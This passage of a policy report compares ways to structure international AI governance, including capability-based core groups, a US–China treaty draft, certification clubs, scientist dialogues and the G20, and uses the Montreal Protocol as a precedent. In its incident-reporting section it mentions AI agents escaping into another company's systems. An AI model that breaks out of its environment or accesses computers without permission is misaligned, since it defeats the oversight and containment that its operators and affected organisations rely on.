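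Exclusion may still have affected the form of China's rival forum. In October 2023 China had only a declaration. Over the next thirteen months it was excluded from AI texts and bodies five times, and eight months after the last exclusion it announced a plan for a full organisation. Chinese officials who wanted one could point to the network of safety institutes as proof that other countries were building institutions without China. American chip controls, which began in 2022, gave them another argument, which an invitation to a summit would not have removed.

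China has also built new institutions in fields where it already belonged to the existing ones. It was a member of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank when it set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. It complained that it had too few votes in the older banks, and the US Congress had delayed a modest increase in its share at the International Monetary Fund for five years. So inclusion might have prevented a rival AI body only if it had given China real influence over the text, which no Western host has offered.

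Hosts excluded Russia more thoroughly than they excluded China, yet Russia joined China's AI organisation instead of founding its own. Resentment is evidently not enough to build a rival forum without money, technology and partners. Those resources also make ambition possible, so the states most able to respond to exclusion with a rival forum are the ones most likely to want one even if they weren't excluded.

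Internal papers and the design of the new bodies could separate the two explanations. The papers would show whether officials proposed the organisation before the allies' network formed or only afterwards. A state reacting to its exclusion from talks on model testing would probably build a body that tests models or represents those who do. The China AI Safety and Development Association fits that description fairly well, but WAICO, which emphasises standards and development, does not.

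The most direct test would be to offer China a seat in the network of institutes and see whether it then put less money and diplomatic effort into the Shanghai organisation. The result would now be hard to interpret, though. The organisation is to have a permanent headquarters, Xi has announced it in person, and 38 governments expect something from it. China could hardly let it decline in exchange for a seat elsewhere, even if it began because China was excluded.

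## Which arrangements keep early talks small without shutting rivals out for good?

Now that China has its own AI organisation, a Western host that excludes China can't assume it will accept an invitation later. But talks among all governments tend to produce weak texts, so hosts still have good reason to start with fewer governments. Researchers and officials have proposed several arrangements that might keep the advantages of a small group without permanently excluding any rival.

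| Arrangement | Who is in the room | How others enter | Why members would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core group chosen by capability | About 16 governments, including China and the United States, with leading AI companies | Meet the criteria at a periodic review, or attend a wider second track | Reputation, and meetings between summits to check progress |
| Rivals first | The United States and China | Sign the treaty those two wrote | Inspections, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
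| Club with a technical standard | Any government that passes an audit | Pass the same audit | Access to members' markets and chips |
| Unofficial dialogue | Scientists and former officials from rival countries | Personal invitation | No duty to comply; participants try to persuade their governments |
| Broad forum with modest principles | The G20: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Endorse the text | Reputation |

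### A core group chosen by capability

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments run the summits after Bletchley and Seoul on two tracks. A core group would negotiate on the most advanced AI, vote on future hosts and set a shared agenda over several years. A larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public. Governments would qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, pool of experts or regulations, and the members would review these criteria from time to time.

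The core group would be small but not an alliance. Velasco and colleagues also warn that China might feel excluded and lose interest if the summits relied too heavily on the network of AI safety institutes. But their list of 16 possible members is less neutral than the criteria. It consists of the ten countries and the European Union that took part in the Bletchley testing statement, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Chinese officials might reasonably see it as the old like-minded group with a few additions.

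The Antarctic Treaty is probably the nearest precedent. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote it in 1959. Any UN member can join, but a newcomer gets a vote only once it does substantial research in Antarctica. India and China both joined in 1983 and had votes by 1985. Similarly, the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, as Wasil and colleagues note. India has held one of these seats for decades while refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a capability test can keep a government in one forum after it has rejected another. The board can still override the test for political reasons, as it did in 1977 when it gave South Africa's seat to Egypt.

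To join an AI core group, a country would have to build more powerful AI, the technology the group is supposed to make safer. Antarctica didn't have this problem, because countries that wanted a vote there had to do more science, which harmed nobody. The effect would probably be small, since governments have much bigger reasons to want powerful AI.

The main weakness is that members could ignore their agreements at little risk. The group also needs hosts willing to set it up, and France and India both preferred to invite widely.

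### Rivals first

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI draft a treaty that starts with the two governments that matter most. It would stop developers from advancing towards AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. MIRI thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods.

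The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and put those above 10<sup>22</sup> under supervision. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility.

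Under one proposed agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others. Everyone on the council would have to approve amendments, while governments outside it could only make suggestions. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. If sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, members could sabotage, seize or bomb it, even in a country that had never signed. A country could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters.

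Scher and colleagues are so hard on outsiders because they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The precedent for this draft is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the draft would also restrict the two leading powers. They would find that harder to accept, and a council of two with the final say would still invite the charge of "nuclear apartheid" that India made against the treaty.

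Scher and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, that neither government wants such a treaty. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. The draft therefore includes a gradual route, in which the two governments would begin with joint declarations and a secure channel, then tell each other about their most important AI systems each year and give notice of large training runs. Other countries could later disclose the same information in the same format.

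The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments had scheduled their AI dialogue for November. They still used different terms. According to CBS News, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout.

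### A club that any government can qualify for

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify governments rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country's laws and regulators hold civilian AI developers to an international minimum standard. Members could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. The proposal excludes military AI, which makes it easier to accept but leaves a large gap.

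This approach, called jurisdictional certification, is attractive to a rival because entry depends on a published test instead of an invitation or shared political values. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a similar standard-setting body that could also monitor compliance. They list persuading governments to take part as a key challenge, and expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

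Civil aviation shows that certification can get a large country to comply. Since 1992 American officials have checked whether foreign aviation authorities meet international safety standards. Airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. India failed in January 2014, hired dozens of inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. The Montreal Protocol is the fullest precedent because its members used both trade limits and money to bring in countries that had stayed out.

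#### How the Montreal Protocol became universal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the mid-1980s the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted strict limits on CFCs, while the European Community, a large exporter, wanted weaker ones. In September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed a compromise in Montreal. Rich members promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries that used small amounts got ten more years.

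The members also agreed to restrict trade with outsiders. They stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990. In 1993 they stopped exporting CFCs to non-parties, and around the same time they stopped importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. These bans gave manufacturers less reason to move to countries outside the treaty and threatened the sales of exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. A non-party was exempt if it proved that it kept to the treaty's limits, so a government could comply without joining.

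China and India still stayed out. They had more than a third of the world's people, used very few CFCs and expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerator. At a London conference in March 1989, their delegates argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the alternatives. In June 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, which the United States had opposed until shortly before. They gave it $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Rich and developing countries each got seven seats on the fund's committee, and decisions needed a majority of both groups.

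China joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1991, and India joined a year later. When East Timor ratified it in September 2009, every country in the world was a member.

The fund also paid for compliance after countries had joined. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China shut nearly all of them in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline. Some Chinese companies later cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and in 2019 they used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

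#### Which of these conditions does AI share?

| Condition | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage over outsiders | Members controlled most of the trade in CFCs | The United States and its allies control the best chips and large markets, but China has chips and a market of its own |
| A way to pay for compliance | A fund for new equipment | Members could offer computing power, testing help or access to models |
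| Substitutes | Companies could sell replacements | No developer has a safe replacement that does everything its riskiest models do |
| Measurement | Governments count tonnes, and scientists sample the air | Outsiders can't see most training, testing or failures |
| Leading producers | Nearly all inside from the start | The United States and China agree on few specific rules |

The biggest difference between AI and CFCs may be that AI lacks substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. It could then support a strict treaty without giving up its business. An AI company that withholds a dangerous model may lose customers to a competitor.

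Measurement is also harder for AI. A kilogram of CFC-11 does much the same damage whenever someone releases it, but the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level falls about threefold a year, according to Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a job that takes 16 chips today would need less than one after three years. An audit standard based on computing power would soon miss models it was meant to cover, and withholding chips would give members less leverage.

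A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be hard to enforce, because customs officers would struggle to tell which AI system had helped to design a car, for example. The ozone negotiators had a similar problem when they considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. They gave up the idea in 1993 because customs officers could not reliably identify these products.

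The conditions that make payment work also exist in AI, at least for some countries. Help with testing might persuade Indonesia or Kenya to adopt a standard, much as money for factories persuaded India, but it would be worth far less to China.

The ozone case is also an imperfect match for the main rivalry in AI. The United States and the European Community disagreed about CFCs, but both were part of the treaty in 1987. China and India were important because of the CFCs they might use in future. The treaty is therefore good evidence that founders can attract rising countries later, but much weaker evidence that they can start without one of the two leading powers.

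### Unofficial talks between scientists

Unofficial dialogues can start before governments are ready to negotiate. The International Dialogues on AI Safety first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern AI, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they proposed that national AI safety authorities register advanced models, report incidents to one another and prepare for emergencies. The dialogues met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

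By the end of 2026, governments had adopted little of this in binding form. The US–China incident channel resembles part of the Venice proposal, though officials could easily have thought of a hotline themselves. The clearer results are shared ideas and texts. The 30 contributors to the two-track summit plan included Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and other Chinese specialists, as well as Google DeepMind staff. Velasco and colleagues caution, however, that not every contributor supports every recommendation.

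The nearest precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake recorders to detect secret nuclear tests without the need for many foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Kennedy that he would accept three stations with these recorders on Soviet territory. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where checking was hardest.

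Scientists can solve a technical problem and get the answer to a head of government, but they can't make the political decision. That is the main weakness of talks between scientists on AI as well. These talks do keep rivals in contact at very little cost, and a government can let its scientists explore an idea without admitting any interest in it.

### A broad forum with modest principles

Britain's planned Manchester Compact would start with more governments and require less of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office has promised that Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which gives them a small incentive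 to comply.

The G20 includes China, the United States, Russia and India, so Britain would not have to choose between the rivals. But even a forum with fixed members can exclude one of them. In November 2025 Trump said he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the Miami summit.

In 2019 China endorsed AI principles based on a text from a group it did not belong to. The OECD, which also does not include Russia or India, adopted its principles that May. The next month G20 ministers, including those from all three countries, endorsed principles drawn from them. The G20 principles were very general, however, and it is hard to point to anything that Chinese developers did differently as a result.

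The G20's main weakness is that it cannot enforce what it agrees, and the United States opposes giving that power to anyone else. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that American officials planned to press members in September not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada was expected to argue for more attention to safety. Stan points out that national regulators can still cite G20 wording when they act at home, so even a modest text could be useful.

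Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so Britain may have little domestic law to cite. That gives Burnham more freedom to negotiate, but other governments may wonder why they should pass laws that Britain hasn't passed.

### One rule in five forums

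Suppose governments want developers to report any serious AI incident within five days to their own government, which would then immediately warn the others. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 would clearly qualify. Some existing deadlines are shorter. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm, and Chinese rules on major cybersecurity incidents set deadlines in hours.

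A fixed deadline is easy to evade if nobody defines when it begins. Under the International Health Regulations, governments have 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization of a possible international emergency, but the 24 hours start only once they have assessed the event. In December 2019 the organisation learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a city website. The deadline in an AI rule would need to start when the developer first learns of the incident, not when officials decide it was serious.

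**The capability-based core group** would probably agree on the rule in principle but stall over what a report should contain. A useful account of the Hugging Face incident would explain how the agents got out, which could also help someone break into similar systems. American officials would be very unlikely to send that to Beijing, and Chinese officials would be just as reluctant to send a similar account to Washington. The members might settle for a short warning that names the affected product and the kind of harm, and leave the technical details to the companies involved.

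The United States and China already have a channel for warning each other about incidents. What they have published about it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline, so either could stay silent without breaking a promise. They might also stop talking when they most need to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The draft treaty would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain, after which the other could request an inspection. But those deadlines start only when a government raises a concern, and it can't raise one about an incident that a company has hidden. The treaty's protection for whistleblowers would help reveal such incidents.

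**The certification club** would make the most progress on formal compliance. Auditors could check that a country had a reporting law, that its regulator had staff and that companies had filed reports. They would have more trouble finding unreported incidents, much as the Financial Action Task Force found good laws more often than good results. Members would then struggle to enforce the penalty. If the United States refused certification, they would have to shut out the American AI that many of their own companies depend on, and most would look for an exception.

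Scientists in an unofficial dialogue would be well placed to write the definition. They could agree, for example, that an agent accessing outside computers without permission counts even if it does no damage. They could also draft a common form and test it on past incidents, but they can't require companies to fill it in.

**The G20** includes governments that could require developers to report incidents, but they may not agree on a deadline. Burnham's guardrails call for developers to be "quick to report incidents", which the United States would find much easier to sign than "within five days". It would probably also object to a new office to receive the reports. Britain accepts fixed deadlines at home, where its cybersecurity bill requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the G20 text stays vague, the AI Security Institute could put the five-day deadline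 in its proposed standards, and governments that wanted the rule could adopt it without waiting for the United States or China.
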